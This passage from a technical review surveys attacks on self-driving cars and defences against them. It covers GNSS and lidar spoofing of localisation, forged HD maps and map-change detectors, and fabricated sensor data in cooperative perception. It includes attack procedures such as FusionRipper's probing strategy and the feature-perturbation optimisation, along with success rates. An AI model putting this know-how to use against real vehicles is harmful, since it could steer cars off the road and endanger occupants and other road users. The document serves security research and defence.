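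The remedy could make a forged map more dangerous. If an attacker adds a bend to the map of a straight road, a network that predicts the car will follow the mapped lane will wrongly predict a turn, while one that extends the car's current direction will be correct. Hallgarten and colleagues didn't test this case. A developer who adopts the method would need to check the map first, or make a second prediction from movement alone and compare it with the map-based one.

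## Attacks on the vehicle's position within the map

If a vehicle's estimate of its position or heading (its pose) is wrong, it will misplace every mapped lane line and sign, even if the map is correct. The error displaces all of these features together, and this kind of error reduced the accuracy of Peng and colleagues' mapping model the most. An attacker who can change the pose estimate does not need access to the map, its supplier or its contributors.

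### From a wrong pose to a wrong path

A sideways error in position shifts all map features by the same distance. A heading error rotates the map around the vehicle, so the shift grows with distance:

sideways shift = distance × tan(heading error).

A heading error of 1 degree shifts a mapped lane line by 0.17 metres at 10 metres ahead and by 0.87 metres at 50 metres. The map may still look right near the vehicle while the error farther ahead puts the planned path over the edge of the lane.

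If the estimated position is half a metre to the right of the true one, the car steers half a metre to the left to reach what its software calculates as the lane centre. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) calculate that on a local road, an error of 0.295 metres takes the car to the lane line, 0.895 metres takes it off the road, and 2.405 metres puts it in the oncoming lane. On a highway, an error of 1.945 metres takes it off the road.

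Other software in the vehicle may not detect an attack on localisation. In Baidu Apollo, a Chinese driving system used in robotaxis, the perception module reported only obstacles, and the system relied entirely on localisation to detect that the car was leaving its lane.

### How a filter combines the sensors

Apollo's localisation combines three sources. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation 200 times a second, and the software adds up these measurements to track movement, so their small errors add up too. A satellite receiver gives an absolute position once a second, but buildings can reflect the signals. Lidar scan matching gives a position five times a second by finding the shift and rotation that best fit the latest laser points to a stored map. Rain, fog or an outdated map makes the matching less accurate.

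A Kalman filter predicts the position from the inertial sensors, then corrects it with each satellite or lidar measurement. In one dimension, let P be the square of the prediction's expected error and R the square of the measurement's. The filter calculates

K = P / (P + R)

new position = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

new P = (1 − K) × P.

The value of R comes from the sensor's own software, so the filter weights a measurement by its stated uncertainty rather than by its actual error. To limit the damage from bad measurements, Apollo applies a chi-squared test, which treats a measurement as an outlier if

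(measurement − prediction)² / (P + R) > 3.841.

Suppose the prediction and a false satellite position both have an expected error of 5 centimetres. The test then rejects any satellite position more than 14 centimetres from the prediction. K, the fraction of that distance by which the estimate moves, is 0.5, so a false position just inside the limit moves the estimate by 7 centimetres. If the prediction's expected error rises to 50 centimetres, the limit widens to 98 centimetres and K rises to 0.99, so a single false position can move the estimate by almost a metre.

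The correction also reduces the prediction's expected error to about 5 centimetres. If lidar then gives the true position with a stated error of 30 centimetres, the limit for accepting it is only 60 centimetres, so the filter rejects the correct measurement. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. The real filter also tracks speed and heading, but there too, uncertainty gives a false measurement more weight and makes it easier to accept.

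### FusionRipper

Shen and colleagues searched for the most damaging false satellite positions over ten-second periods. On a simulated drive without sensor noise, the vehicle's estimated position never moved more than 0.076 metres, because lidar kept correcting it. On a recorded drive in Sunnyvale, California, the error stayed below the 0.895 metres needed to leave a local road in 76 percent of the periods, but in 14 percent it grew exponentially and exceeded 2 metres. This take-over effect was most strongly associated with high uncertainty in the filter and in the lidar position.

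An attacker outside the car can't see these values. In FusionRipper, the attack the researchers designed, the attacker therefore starts by adding a small constant error to the satellite position and watching how the car moves. If the car drifts within its lane, the filter is probably relying heavily on the satellite position, and the attacker rapidly increases the error.

The attacker must be able to follow the car, control the position its receiver calculates, and track the car's true position to within centimetres. The false signal must also have about the same stated uncertainty as a real one. The attacker doesn't need access to the car's software.

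Shen and colleagues tested FusionRipper on six recorded drives. When the attack could last two minutes, it succeeded in at least 97 percent of attempts to take the car off the road and 91.3 percent of attempts to put it on the wrong side. These figures use the best attack settings for each drive, which an attacker wouldn't know in advance. Settings chosen from other drives succeeded in 84.2 and 80.7 percent of attempts on average. Random false positions rarely worked against Apollo, with success rates of 3.7 and 0.2 percent on the Sunnyvale drive.

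In a simulator running the whole Apollo system, the car hit a barrier or a traffic sign. The researchers did not attack a real vehicle. They could obtain only one production-grade filter, Apollo's, so the 2020 results don't show how other companies' vehicles or current versions of Apollo would respond. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists satellite spoofing as a way to force a car off the road only if the satellite position dominates the fusion.

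Checking a vehicle's satellite-derived positions for impossible jumps is not enough to stop a careful attacker. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) points out that a false track can pass consistency checks if it fits both the vehicle's actual motion and the road network.

### Attacks on lidar scan matching

Scan matching depends on where the surrounding objects are. A long wall beside the road fixes the car's sideways position but gives little information about how far along the road it is, because the wall looks the same after the car moves forward. A few posts or a building corner may provide most of the evidence for the car's position along the road. If these objects all lie in one part of the lidar's view, an attacker can disrupt the match by changing only that part.

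*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a vulnerability score. The program finds the direction in which the match is least certain, identifies the points that most constrain the match in that direction, and checks whether those points lie close together as seen from the vehicle. Scores tend to be high in open areas and low on streets enclosed by buildings. An operator could use the same score to find the vulnerable places on a route.

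The attack uses laser light from the roadside to remove real points from the scan or add false ones. The researchers tested it outdoors on a small ground vehicle with three localisation algorithms. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the estimated position.

| Algorithm | Points removed | False points added |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

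The paper's headline figure, errors above 4.2 metres for all three algorithms, applies only to attacks that remove points. Of the three, only hdl_localization matches scans against a map made beforehand. The other two build a local map as they go (simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM), so their results apply less directly to a car that uses a stored HD map.

SLAMSpoof assumes that the attacker knows the vehicle's fixed route and lidar model and can place a device beside the route. It also assumes that the vehicle localises itself by lidar alone. Many autonomous cars combine lidar with inertial sensors and satellite positioning, so the result does not show that the attack would work against a filter like Apollo's.

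Nagata and colleagues suggested two countermeasures, adding inertial sensors and using lidars that recognise their own pulses. Two later studies by overlapping teams found weaknesses in both countermeasures. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) moved the false points in a coordinated pattern so that errors built up in one direction. In simulations of a feature-rich campus, this caused errors of at least 3 metres in 87.2 percent of trials, compared with 22.8 percent for a fixed false wall. Two of the three algorithms tested used inertial data. The attack succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time in an indoor test, but the lidar was an older model that lacked protection against outside pulses.

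In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) then attacked a lidar with this protection. A moving mirror beside the route reflected the lidar's own pulses, which the sensor accepted as genuine. The mirror caused position errors of 3.5 to 6.0 metres in three algorithms on an electric wheelchair. The attacker has to know the route and place the mirror close to it, because choosing the mirror's position carefully gave little advantage beyond 3 metres. None of the algorithms in either study used satellite positioning or wheel sensors, which *MirrorDrift* suggests as further protection.

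Inertial data can provide a better defence if the software also keeps it separate from the lidar. *D-SLAMSpoof* presents a check that compares the vehicle's speed and direction as estimated from lidar with those estimated from inertial sensors alone. If they disagree too much, the vehicle discards the lidar estimate and relies on the inertial sensors until the attack ends. In simulation, the check detected 97 percent of the attacks' effects, and 96 percent of its alarms were correct. Inertial errors accumulate, so the vehicle can use this fallback only for a short time.

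### Comparing the position with lane lines

A camera can measure how far the car is from the lane lines without using its position on the map. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, built a defence called LD³ on this comparison. The software calculates the car's sideways distance from the lane centre twice, once from the filter's position on the lane map and once from the detected lane lines. It then adds up any unusual disagreement, in metres:

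new total = max(0, old total + |map distance − camera distance| − 0.6).

The car raises an alarm when the total exceeds 0.1. In normal driving the disagreement stayed below 0.6 metres, so the total remained at zero. A disagreement of 0.63 metres would trigger the alarm after four readings, or about a fifth of a second.

After an alarm, the car brakes to a stop in its lane. While braking, it steers by a combination of the two estimates, with less weight on the one that strays further from the lane centre. It does this because braking doesn't correct the steering. On one highway recording, more than 75 percent of the detected attacks would still have reached their goal if the car had braked while steering by the filter's position.

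Shen and colleagues tested LD³ on 562 FusionRipper attacks added to recorded drives. It detected all of them without a false alarm, and the car stopped within its lane every time. But the researchers chose the alarm settings using the same recordings. A separate night drive of about 25 kilometres also produced no false alarms, but it was too short to measure the rate of rare false alarms, which could stop a robotaxi in traffic.

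The recorded drives may also overstate how early detection happens, because the researchers shifted the filter's position one way and the camera measurement the other, which appears to make the disagreement between them twice the reported deviation. In simulations where the car responded to the attack, its maximum distance from the lane centre averaged 0.43 to 0.69 metres, depending on the scenario, and it still stopped in its lane.

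The researchers also tested LD³ on a car-sized vehicle in a parking lot at up to 9 mph. The vehicle stopped within 10 centimetres of the lane centre, but without LD³ they had to stop it before it hit the kerb. They inserted recorded position errors into the software and took the lane lines from the map, so the trial tested the response but not the satellite attack or the camera.

An attacker who wants to avoid the alarm has to keep the position error small. Shen and colleagues calculate that this error can be at most 0.7 metres when lane detection is accurate, 0.99 metres when lane detection has an average error in the attacker's favour, and 1.29 metres when it has a rare large one. To reach the higher limits, the attacker would have to know the alarm settings, predict where lane detection will fail, and control the filter's position precisely at that moment. The researchers note that even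 1.29 metres is less than the 1.3 metres needed to leave the local roads in their recordings. But on the narrower roads assumed in the 2020 study, 0.895 metres was enough.

To cause a larger error without being detected, an attacker must also falsify the lane lines. The known methods place a pattern on the road, but an attacker using FusionRipper can't predict where the filter will become vulnerable, and so wouldn't know where to put the pattern. Shen and colleagues consider a coordinated attack impractical for this reason, but they did not test one. An attacker with more control over the position estimate might not have to wait for a vulnerable moment.

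An attacker can make the car stop more easily than steer it off the road. A false lane pattern alone could trigger the alarm and stop the car in its lane, even though its position was correct. Shen and colleagues simulated what happens after such an alarm and found that the car moved only 0.08 metres from the lane centre on average. The car therefore stays in its lane, but it can still block traffic or be hit from behind.

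LD³ also has to switch off where there are no lane markings, as at many junctions, but only 15 of 1,813 FusionRipper attempts reached their goal in such places. It can't detect an error in the car's position along the road either, because lane lines look much the same 10 metres further on. A car with that error could stay centred in its lane and still stop beyond a stop line or begin a turn too early.

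### False poses in a shared map

A car with a false pose can damage a shared map it contributes to, even when its camera and neural network work correctly. Its software measures a sign's position relative to the car, then uses the car's pose to calculate the sign's position on the map. The car therefore reports a correctly observed sign at the wrong location, with a valid signature.

*DisorientLiDAR* (2025) describes earlier lidar attacks that produced wrong poses and distorted the attacked system's own map. None of the attacks in this section included an upload to a crowdsourced map, so their effect on such a map remains an inference.

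A supplier that compares neighbouring lane lines would miss some of these errors, because a false pose shifts all the lines together without changing the distances between them. Aligning the drive with others, as Xie and colleagues' system does, could reveal the shift. This would not work if the road is so quiet that there are no other drives to compare, or if a roadside attack misleads every passing car in the same way.

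Contributors could run a check like LD³ before uploading and mark their observations as unreliable after an alarm. This would catch large sideways errors, but the alarm settings allow more error than is acceptable in a map. A car half a metre out of position would not trigger the alarm, and every lane line it reported would be off by the same amount.

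## Checking the map against the vehicle's own sensors

A correctly signed map can still be wrong, so an operator also needs to test its contents. Rules can reject geometry that no real road could have. A trained network can compare the map with camera images and flag differences, and simpler code can compare the shape of the mapped road with the lane the camera detects. An attack on the camera can also trigger the last two checks, so after an alarm the vehicle has to work out which source is wrong.

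### Rules that every map should satisfy

*Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification* (He, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow that builds lane maps from public road data for the German state of Lower Saxony and checks them without a reference map. The software divides the road into short lane sections and tests each one against rules written in formal logic. Every boundary point needs a height, every boundary needs at least two distinct points, no section may follow itself, and no lane in a built-up area may have a turning radius below 10 metres. The output lists the sections that break a rule, so an engineer can find the fault.

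None of the 45 maps tested broke the first three rules, and none of 13 maps broke the rule on turning radius. The researchers then damaged a map of Braunschweig by deleting heights, narrowing lanes and linking sections to themselves, with ten defects of each type. The software found all 30 defects without a false alarm. The result is limited because every defect broke a rule that the software already contained. The researchers caution that passing the rules does not fully prove that a map is correct.

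An attacker who knows the rules can satisfy them. Suppose the attacker moves both boundaries of a lane one metre sideways over 50 metres of road. The connections stay the same and the width barely changes. If the shift follows half a cosine wave, its tightest radius is

2 × 50² / (π² × 1) ≈ 507 metres,

about fifty times the 10-metre minimum. The widened lanes in the map-tampering study by Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues would also pass a rule against narrow lanes, although a limit on how quickly the width may change could catch the cruder versions. Rule checks are therefore useful mainly against corrupted files and careless forgeries. They are cheap, and no attack on the cameras can affect them.

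### Trust but Verify and its real map changes

To find a plausible error, software has to compare the map with the road. In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2021) published the first dataset for this task, which they call map change detection. While working at Argo AI, a developer of self-driving cars, they searched thousands of hours of recordings that a fleet had made over more than nine months. One panel of reviewers identified each change, a second confirmed it and a third described it. The dataset contains 1,043 recordings from six cities, averaging 54 seconds, and more than 200 show a real change to lanes or pedestrian crossings. Lambert and Hays concentrated on permanent changes because they think a vehicle's object detection should deal with cones and temporary barriers, so their results provide little evidence about false reports of road works.

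Real road changes are so rare and unpredictable that nobody can plan a drive to record them. Lambert and Hays kept all the real changes for testing and trained their networks on 799 recordings whose correct maps they altered with a script, which is much easier than producing realistic sensor data. The script made six types of change, such as adding or deleting a crossing, adding a cycle lane, or changing the colour of a lane marking. The training examples thus pair genuine images with false maps, as an attack with a forged map would, but the script doesn't look for the most harmful change.

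The networks receive the map as a picture, drawn either from the front camera's viewpoint or from overhead. Some versions stack this picture on the camera image at the input, along with labels from another network that marks lanes and crossings. Others process the map and the camera image separately and combine the results later. The score is the average of the share of changed scenes that the network flags and the share of unchanged scenes that it doesn't flag, so guessing would score 50 percent.

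| Version | Score on synthetic changes | Score on real changes | Real changes flagged | Unchanged scenes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view, stacked | 84% | 72% | 67% | 78% |
| Camera view, combined later | 81% | 50% | 13% | 86% |
| Overhead view, stacked | 91% | 67% | 58% | 77% |
| Overhead view, combined later | 87% | 58% | 43% | 72% |
| Overhead view, map only | 89% | 58% | 50% | 65% |

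The camera view has an advantage in this table because Lambert and Hays scored it only on changes visible to the front camera. When they counted every change within 20 metres, the camera view also scored 67 percent.

The last row explains part of the gap between synthetic and real changes. A network that never received a picture of the road still scored 89 percent on synthetic changes, because it learned to recognise traces of the editing, such as an asymmetrical arrangement of crossings. A detector can therefore score well on scripted edits by spotting flaws in them rather than by comparing the map with the road. A careful forger would leave fewer traces and could test a forgery on a copy of the detector first.

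Lambert and Hays concluded that their networks were not yet accurate enough for use on a vehicle. They also assumed that the vehicle's exact pose was known, and an error in the pose could make a correct map look out of date.

### Diff-Net and traffic lights

*Diff-Net* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) got better results on the narrower task of finding traffic lights that were missing from Baidu's map or that the map still showed after their removal. It draws the mapped lights as shapes in the camera view. One network extracts features from this drawing and another from the camera picture. *Diff-Net* then calculates the difference between the two sets of features at three levels of detail and marks each light as correct, to be added or to be deleted.

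On separate images with synthetic changes, Diff-Net reached a mAP of 87.6, compared with 43.7 for a conventional method that first detects the lights in the picture and then compares them with the map. In 44 video clips of real changes from four Chinese cities, Diff-Net identified the type of change correctly 72.5 percent of the time, or 81.0 percent when it also used earlier frames. The conventional method was correct 55.8 percent of the time. The researchers chose clips in which a light had changed, so the test doesn't measure how often false alarms would occur on ordinary roads. Traffic lights are also compact and regular in shape, and He and colleagues exclude irregularly shaped map elements from their method.

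### Newer detectors

If a detector reports only "changed" or "unchanged", someone still has to search the map for the error. In *ExelMap*, Wild, Ericson and colleagues (2024) therefore built a network that marks each map element as unchanged, inserted or deleted. They suspect that such networks tend to reproduce the old map because changed elements are rare in training. A network that did this would be poor at detecting a forged map.

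*RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested another detector on real changes to crossings from Lambert and Hays's dataset. The detector flagged 48.9 percent of the changes and wrongly flagged 34 percent of the unchanged scenes. Its average score was 57.4 percent, compared with 54.1 percent for the original method in the same test. Both scores are close to what guessing would achieve. The 2021 scores of around 70 percent also included changes to lanes, so they are not directly comparable.

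Better training data can make tests more trustworthy. *ArgoTweak* (Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt, 2025) uses training maps that people edited by hand to imitate realistic changes, for example by widening a road and adjusting all its lanes to match. A network trained on scripted edits scored 36 points lower on real changes than on its own validation set. Training on the hand-edited maps cut the gap to 3.5 points. A small gap makes the score on artificial changes a good guide to performance on real ones, though both scores could still be low. The version with the most detailed change labels averaged 64.6 percent across four types of change.

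Flagging a change is also easier than drawing the new road correctly. On ArgoTweak data, the same version had an average precision of 78.5 for unchanged elements and 14.0 for changed ones. The ordinary score over all elements was 78.8, so a developer who looked only at that score could wrongly believe that the network corrects false maps, when it mostly preserves the parts that were already right.

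*SceneEdited* (2025), a benchmark for updating three-dimensional maps, still uses simulated changes, which it combines with real camera and lidar recordings. It compares the projected changes with the lidar scans and removes any that other objects would have hidden from the camera. Across these studies, the published scores for lanes and crossings have not clearly improved since 2021, although the tests differ and companies may have better unpublished detectors.

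### Comparing the shape of the road

A simpler check compares only the shape of the road. *A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks* (Sato, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents one called LaneGuard. It protects lane-centring systems, which keep an ordinary car in its lane, against attacks on the camera. It uses the map as the trusted source, and the map can be as simple as OpenStreetMap.

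The software estimates the car's heading from two successive satellite positions and rotates the mapped route to match. It then shifts the route sideways so that it passes through the car. This step is necessary because a navigation map shows the middle of the road rather than each lane. Finally, the software calculates the area between the route and the detected lane centre over the next 20 metres:

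δ = ∫₀²⁰ |route(x) − lane centre(x)| dx.

LaneGuard raises an alarm if δ exceeds 89.8 square metres, which corresponds to an average separation of about 4.5 metres. With this threshold, it detected 89 percent of 80 simulated attacks. It also gave a false alarm in 12 percent of the frames from ordinary driving, or about seven minutes in every hour. Some false alarms occurred because the software matched the car to the wrong point on the road, so the mapped bend began too early. Others occurred when the car was not pointing exactly along the road.

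Combining several frames did not help, because successive frames tended to contain the same error. A highway trial produced no false alarms, but it covered only 2 kilometres, about a minute's drive at the test speed of 120 km/h.

Sato and colleagues did not test LaneGuard on false maps, and its design limits its use against them. LaneGuard shifts the route to the car's position, so it can't detect a mapped road that runs parallel to the real one. It would also miss a false change of direction unless the change were large. Two straight lines that separate at an angle θ enclose 200 × tan θ square metres over 20 metres, so they reach the threshold only at about 24 degrees. A check with an accurate HD map and a better position estimate could use a much lower threshold. The researchers also note that an attacker might stay below the threshold by drawing the car out of its lane gradually, but they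 left this attack for later work.

### Why most alarms can be false

The rarity of map errors makes even an accurate detector hard to use. As an illustration, suppose that 1 map tile in 1,000 is wrong, and that a detector catches 90 percent of the errors and gives a false alarm on 2 percent of correct tiles. Among 10,000 tiles, 10 are wrong and 9,990 are correct. The detector then produces

- 10 × 0.90 = 9 true alarms
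- 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false alarms.

Only 9 of about 209 alarms, or 4 percent, are real. If each tile is 30 metres long and the car crosses them end to end, it gets an alarm about every 1.4 kilometres.

The assumed error rate is plausible for a neglected map. Lambert and Hays estimate that up to 7 in 1,000 tiles of that size changed within five months in Pittsburgh, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. If nobody updated the maps for those five months, about 24 percent of the illustrative detector's alarms would be real in Pittsburgh and 3 percent in Palo Alto. Their best network in the table has a detection rate of 67 percent and a false-alarm rate of 22 percent, so if 1 tile in 1,000 were wrong, only about 3 in 1,000 of its alarms would be real.

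A second check raises the share of alarms that are real if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If the operator acts only when two drives both produce an alarm, 67 percent of the alarms in this example are real, but the share of errors detected falls from 90 to 81 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because a faded line that causes a detector error on one drive may well cause the same error on the next. Deliberate forgeries also don't occur at the rate of ordinary road changes. Staff who see hundreds of false alarms may overlook the one that an attacker caused.

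### Choosing a source after an alarm

If the mapped lane lies a metre to the left of the lane the camera detects, the map may be false, something may have misled the camera, or the vehicle's estimated position may be wrong. If only some of the mapped lines are out of place, the estimated position is probably not the cause. An error that fades as the car passes suggests that a roadside light misled the camera. The studies described here did not test whether a vehicle could use such clues to tell which source was wrong.

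A vehicle can reject part of a map and keep the rest. In *M3TR*, Immel, Fehler and colleagues (2024) trained a network to keep the valid parts of an old map and draw the missing parts from sensor data. During training, they hid different parts of the map, such as the car's own lane or its whole road. The resulting network performed about as well as several networks that each specialised in one type of missing information. But the method assumes that the vehicle already knows which parts are invalid. If a change detector supplies that information, every error it misses stays in the map, and every false alarm removes a correct element.

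Discarding suspect map elements can also improve localisation. When Du and colleagues excluded elements that their network judged outdated, the average sideways error in the vehicle's position fell from 16.3 to 12.5 centimetres.

A vehicle could accept a restriction from either its map or its sensors but remove one only when both agree. It would slow for a crossing that only the map shows, and stop for a barrier that only its sensors detect. If the map shows a clear lane where the camera detects a solid edge, the vehicle would stay on its side of the edge. This policy reduces the risk of a collision but causes more unnecessary stops.

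None of these studies sets a rule for when a vehicle should slow down or stop. One reasonable limit is the speed at which it can stop within the stretch of road that its sensors show reliably. Suppose that this distance is 30 metres, that the car takes half a second to react, and that it brakes at a gentle 3 metres per second squared. Its speed *v* in metres per second must then satisfy

0.5v + v²/6 ≤ 30,

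which gives a maximum of 12 metres per second, or 43 km/h. On a motorway, slowing to that speed because of a false alarm could itself cause a collision. The vehicle might instead slow gradually while it looks for further evidence, and stop only if the disagreement affects the path directly ahead.

If vehicles stop when the map and sensors disagree, an attacker could halt them by causing a disagreement, without making either version convincing. A roadside pattern would affect the cars that pass it, while one false map entry could stop every car that uses the map at the same place. No public test appears to have measured this risk for a map check. An operator could look for many alarms at one location soon after a map update, and withdraw the update after a review. But if vehicles restored the old map automatically, an attacker could use false alarms to remove a genuine safety update.

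### When the cameras are under attack

If a physical attack on the cameras uses a light or pattern to make a correctly mapped lane appear in the wrong place, the check correctly reports that the cameras and map disagree, but the error is in the camera data. A vehicle that always favors its cameras would then discard the correct map and follow the false lane. LaneGuard avoids this by favoring the map, but that would fail if someone had forged the map. If a vehicle always favors the same source, an attacker knows which one to falsify.

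An attacker who falsifies the map and the sensor data in the same way can prevent the alarm. A forged map might omit a fork while a roadside light makes the fork look like a straight road. This takes more effort and coordination than either attack alone. But at some forks the attacker may need only the forged map, because a model such as MapTR sometimes draws a fork as a straight road without any attack.

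A developer can have a network draw the road from the camera image without seeing the map, then compare the drawing with the map. This prevents the network from copying a forged map, but it may reduce accuracy. In both the traffic-light test and the experiments by Lambert and Hays, the best methods combined the map and the camera image before deciding whether they matched.

Lidar can check the map independently of the cameras, especially where a kerb or barrier marks the edge of the road. It is less useful for painted markings, which Sato and colleagues describe as hard for sensors other than cameras to detect. A forged map that moves a lane through a concrete barrier would therefore be easier to expose than one that moves a painted line across open asphalt. To check the painted line, the vehicle may need observations from other vehicles, which it must also check.

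## False sensor data from other vehicles

A vehicle gains most from another vehicle's sensor data in places its own sensors cannot see, such as behind a parked van, but it has no observations of its own there to check that data against. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem verification asymmetry. An attacker who controls one vehicle in a collaborative perception system can use this asymmetry to hide false data, although some attacks also work when the false data concerns cars that the receiver can see.

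### From one car's lidar to another car's list of objects

The best-studied systems use lidar and intermediate fusion, in which vehicles share neural features. They repeat five steps, typically ten times a second:

1. Each vehicle's network encodes its lidar scan. It divides the surrounding ground into a grid and calculates a list of numbers for each cell from the laser points there. A typical research model uses 704 by 200 cells, each 40 centimetres square, with 64 numbers per cell.
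2. The vehicle transmits these features, together with its pose and the time of the scan.
3. The receiving vehicle uses the two poses to shift and rotate the features into its own coordinates.
4. Its network fuses the aligned features with its own, for example by calculating how much weight to give each vehicle in each cell.
5. The network detects objects in the combined grid and gives each one a box, a type and a confidence score.

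In early fusion, the receiver does all the encoding. In late fusion, each sender detects objects itself, and the receiver only merges the bounding boxes.

All three methods depend on the sender's stated pose, so an attacker can misplace everything the sender saw by falsifying the pose alone.

### What an attacker can change

| Shared data | What the attacker can change | What the receiver can test | What the receiver can't see |
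|---|---|---|---|
| Laser points (early fusion) | The position of each point | Whether the points fit the lidar's beam angles and leave a shadow behind each object | Whether a laser pulse really came back from there |
| Neural features (intermediate fusion) | Any number in the grid | Whether the numbers lie in their normal range | The laser points behind the numbers |
| Object boxes (late fusion) | Boxes added, moved or left out | Whether each box has a plausible size, place and movement | All the sensor evidence for the box |

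Digital signatures don't prevent an attacker from sending false data, because the attacker alters the data before signing it. The attacker can also omit objects. If only the attacker's vehicle can see a pedestrian and it leaves her out, no other vehicle has evidence to contradict it. The receiver is then no worse off than if it had received no shared data, unless its planner treats the missing report as evidence that the road is clear.

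For intermediate fusion, the attacker has to solve an optimisation problem. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, and *GLST* (2026) state it in similar forms, which amount to

max over δ of L( D(A(F₀, F₁, …, Fₐ + δ)), Y ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

- F₀ stands for the receiver's own features, F₁ and so on for those of honest vehicles, and Fₐ for the features that the attacker's vehicle would honestly send.
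- δ is the change that the attacker adds to Fₐ.
- A is the fusion step and D the detection step, so D(A(…)) is the list of objects the receiver ends up with.
- Y is the list it would have produced without the attack.
- L measures how far the two lists differ, which is the detection error that the attacker wants to maximise.
- ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, for example the largest change to any single number, and ε is the limit on it.

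To attack one place, the attacker uses an L that counts only the boxes there. With a copy of the model, the attacker can calculate how each shared number affects L and adjust the numbers step by step.

The limit ε on the size of a change has less practical meaning here than in attacks on photographs, where a small change stays invisible to people. This is because nobody looks at the shared features, and even a small change to them can insert a whole car.

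### Inserting and removing cars

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, is the first full study of attacks that insert or remove an object at a chosen place. An earlier attack, by James Tu and colleagues in 2021, produced as many detection errors as possible without controlling where they appeared. It also assumed that the attacker already had every vehicle's data for the current frame.

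A live attacker has to send the false data before seeing the receiver's features for that frame. Zhang, Jin and colleagues therefore prepare the attack from the previous frame and then shift it to where the target should be next. If *T* is the time between lidar scans and *t* the longest transmission delay, the optimisation has to finish within

T − 2t.

Scans arrive every 100 milliseconds, and the optimisation took 67 milliseconds on the researchers' in-vehicle computer, so the delay can be at most about 16 milliseconds. There is time for only one optimisation step per frame, which cut the success rate for inserting a car from 60 to 21 percent. Starting from the features of a simulated car and carrying each result over to the next frame raised the rate to 90 percent. The researchers kept the altered features within the range of values seen in normal driving but didn't otherwise limit the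 size of the changes.

In early fusion, the attacker calculates where the lidar beams would have hit an imaginary car and sends those points. To remove a real car, the attacker covers it with points from a shape that the network doesn't recognise as a vehicle. Replacing the car's points with bare ground worked only about 5 percent of the time, because other vehicles still send their own points for the car.

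The researchers tested 300 simulated scenes for insertion and 300 for removal. Each scene had three to five connected vehicles, one of them hostile. The last column gives the loss of average precision (the single-class version of mAP) outside the targeted area.

| Attack | Car inserted | Car removed | Loss elsewhere: insertion, removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 86.0% | 87.3% | 0.4, 0.5 points |
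| Intermediate fusion | 90.0% | 99.3% | 2.0, 3.9 points |
| Late fusion | 98.7% | 0.3% | None |
| Tu's attack on intermediate fusion | 21.7% | 14.0% | 62.8, 61.8 points |

Removal fails in late fusion because an honest vehicle's box for the same car stays on the merged list. The insertion figures use a lenient measure that counts any overlap between a detected box and the target area as success. For intermediate fusion, the average overlap was 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's appendix gives 93.0 percent, rather than 99.3 percent, for what appears to be the same removal attack.

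Late scans and position errors of up to 20 centimetres had little effect on the attacks, and at least 60 percent still succeeded when the researchers dropped a tenth of all messages. The design of the fusion step had more effect. Removing objects was hard against a model that fuses proposed boxes in a second stage, much as late fusion does.

### Tests on recordings from real cars

Zhang, Jin and colleagues also drove three Lincoln cars with lidar and radio links at Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan. They set up eight situations with several other vehicles, recorded five seconds of each, and later added the attacks to the recordings. Insertion attacks worked in 87 percent of the 400 recorded frames against early fusion and 92 percent against intermediate fusion. Removal attacks worked in 79 percent against early fusion and 95 percent against intermediate fusion.

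In one recording, the victim turns right while the attacker's car waits on another road. The attack on early fusion couldn't easily place a car directly in front of the victim, more than 30 metres away, so it inserted a moving car whose path crossed the victim's. Baidu Apollo stopped to give way. In another recording, the victim pulls out of a parking space as a car approaches from behind. The attack on early fusion hid that car for the first 45 of 50 frames, and Apollo reported a collision.

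These tests show that the attacks work on real lidar data and can change the decisions of a complete driving system. But none of the tests involved a car driving while under attack. In a recording, other vehicles don't respond to the victim car's actions, and that car's sensors don't get a new view when it brakes.

### Moving a real car by half a metre

An attacker who inserts a fake car into shared sensor data contradicts any honest vehicle that sees empty road there, and removing a real car leaves laser points that match no detected object. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, May 2026) describes PosePert, an attack that avoids both contradictions by slightly shifting the detected box of a real car. The attacker's vehicle simulates how the car would look to a lidar in the false position, amplifies the resulting features so that they outweigh those from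 honest vehicles, and corrects them with a small neural network. Too much amplification distorts the detected box.

The researchers tried to shift cars by 0.5 to 2 metres in single frames, and counted a shift as successful if the detected box overlapped the false position by more than 0.5. PosePert succeeded in 75 to 94 percent of simulated cases, depending on the model, and in 76 percent of cases from V2X-Real, a dataset recorded by real vehicles. The 2023 method, adapted to the same task, succeeded in only 9 to 15 percent of simulated cases. It left the average overlap almost unchanged, so many of its successes were probably short shifts in which the correct box already overlapped the false position.

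A small shift in a car's apparent position becomes dangerous when the driving software treats it as movement. If a car in the next lane appears to drift half a metre sideways over three frames, or 0.3 seconds, its apparent sideways speed is about 1.7 metres per second. Prediction software that extends this movement for two seconds will place the car 3.3 metres further over, roughly the width of a lane. In the experiments, with shifts of at most 0.5 metres per frame, the tracking error reached about 1.4 metres and the typical prediction error 3 to 5 metres.

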